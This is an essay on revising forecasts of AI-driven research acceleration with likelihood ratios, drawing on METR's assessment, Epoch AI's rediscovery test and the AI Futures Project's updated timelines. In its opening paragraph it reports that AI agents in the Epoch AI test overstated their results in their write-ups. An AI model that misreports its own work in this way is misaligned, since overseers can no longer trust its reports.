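In October, Owen and Bye (2026) reported a more direct test of whether AI can do research alone (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated the results.

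This is only moderate evidence against an imminent explosion. Suppose a result this weak had a 50% chance if an explosion was due by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.63. Multiplying that by METR's ratio of 5 gives 3.1, which raises the middle prior of 10% to 26%, compared with 36% using METR's ratio alone.

The two findings are compatible. METR measured how much faster a company improves its models when people and AI work together, and it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" there. The rediscovery test also used only one human method, and a method that proved hard for these agents to rediscover may not be typical. Repeating the test with twenty methods would be much more informative.

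### How one group changed its forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts much more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the update, the forecasters also put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

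They name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. From its figures they estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario whose predictions for 2025 had been too fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

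A surprise shows that something in the model was probably wrong, but not which way to correct it. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But fewer than one in 25 of the original futures matched. Forecasters usually choose a model's assumptions to make its typical futures plausible, and pay less attention to such extreme ones. Requiring the futures also to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later, so the date depends on which facts the futures have to match. The forecasters say they reached no strong conclusion about why the model had failed, and several of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

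The size of their change is not unreasonable. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 3 would raise a 25% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2027 to 50%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

As in choosing a reference class, it is easy here to count the same evidence in both the prior and the likelihood ratio, because people had been revising their forecasts on related evidence all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward its dates for AI that could replace human programmers, mainly because new models were completing longer coding tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and how much AI was speeding up those companies' programmers as inputs.

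A forecaster who starts from the August numbers must therefore ask how surprising METR's finding was *given* faster coding, rising revenue and the models already released. Much of this had happened at Anthropic, where METR later measured the speed-up. Anthropic had also published an estimate that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's assessment. A forecaster who had already taken that estimate into account should update only on what METR's finding added.

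The overlap between prior and evidence looks limited for the AI Futures Project, since its August model had assigned the 1.7 figure a probability of less than 4%. The overlap would be larger for someone whose prior was high because they believed AI was already transforming research. The last row of the likelihood-ratio table applies to that person, and there the finding raises a prior of 50% only to 64%.

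The forecasting methods in the November update carry a greater risk of double counting. One extrapolates the recent pace of progress, another extrapolates the speed-ups that employees report, and a third extrapolates Anthropic's own graph of how many research tasks it has automated. They give similar dates, but all three rely on data about AI companies' recent progress, much of it from Anthropic. If each method had a likelihood ratio of 5 and they were independent, their combined ratio would be 125, which would raise a prior of 10% to 93%. If they all reflected one underlying fact, the combined ratio would still be 5, and the probability would rise only to 36%.

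The same applies to the alarms that followed. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra wrote the next day that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates. These four alarms share most of their evidence, though a newspaper reader might count them separately. Later that month, Legg gave a 65% probability of minimal AGI before 2028, which is separate evidence only to the extent that it doesn't also rest on METR's assessment.

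### What to watch next

The most useful next observation would distinguish temporary help from self-reinforcing growth, which METR's finding barely did. Suppose a repeat assessment in November 2027 found a pace at least three times the old one. If that result had a 50% chance under self-reinforcing growth and a 5% chance under temporary help, it would favor self-reinforcing growth by a factor of 10. A return to the old pace would point to a one-time jump. The assessment would have to include unreleased models and ideally other developers, for whom a benchmark-heavy index may behave differently.

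A good sign must also be one that people don't already expect. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5% if AI beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, and the median superforecaster put it at 18%. They thought that beating people at day-long research tasks would be weak evidence, because many of them already expected AI to do that by 2027. New rounds of Epoch AI's test, each with a method too recent for the models to have been trained on, would come closer to the month-long projects.

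Testing Tadepalli's explanation requires different data on how quickly Anthropic's research compute has grown compared with its researchers' output. An auditor could check this without publishing the figures. Revenue is a poorer guide, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Over the whole period, OpenAI's revenue grew 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

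Anthropic could let others check its own warning by filing dated forecasts for its next models with METR, which could publish the scores once those models exist. But all of these checks take time, and if the February 2027 date is right, the superhuman researcher will arrive nine months before the repeat assessment.
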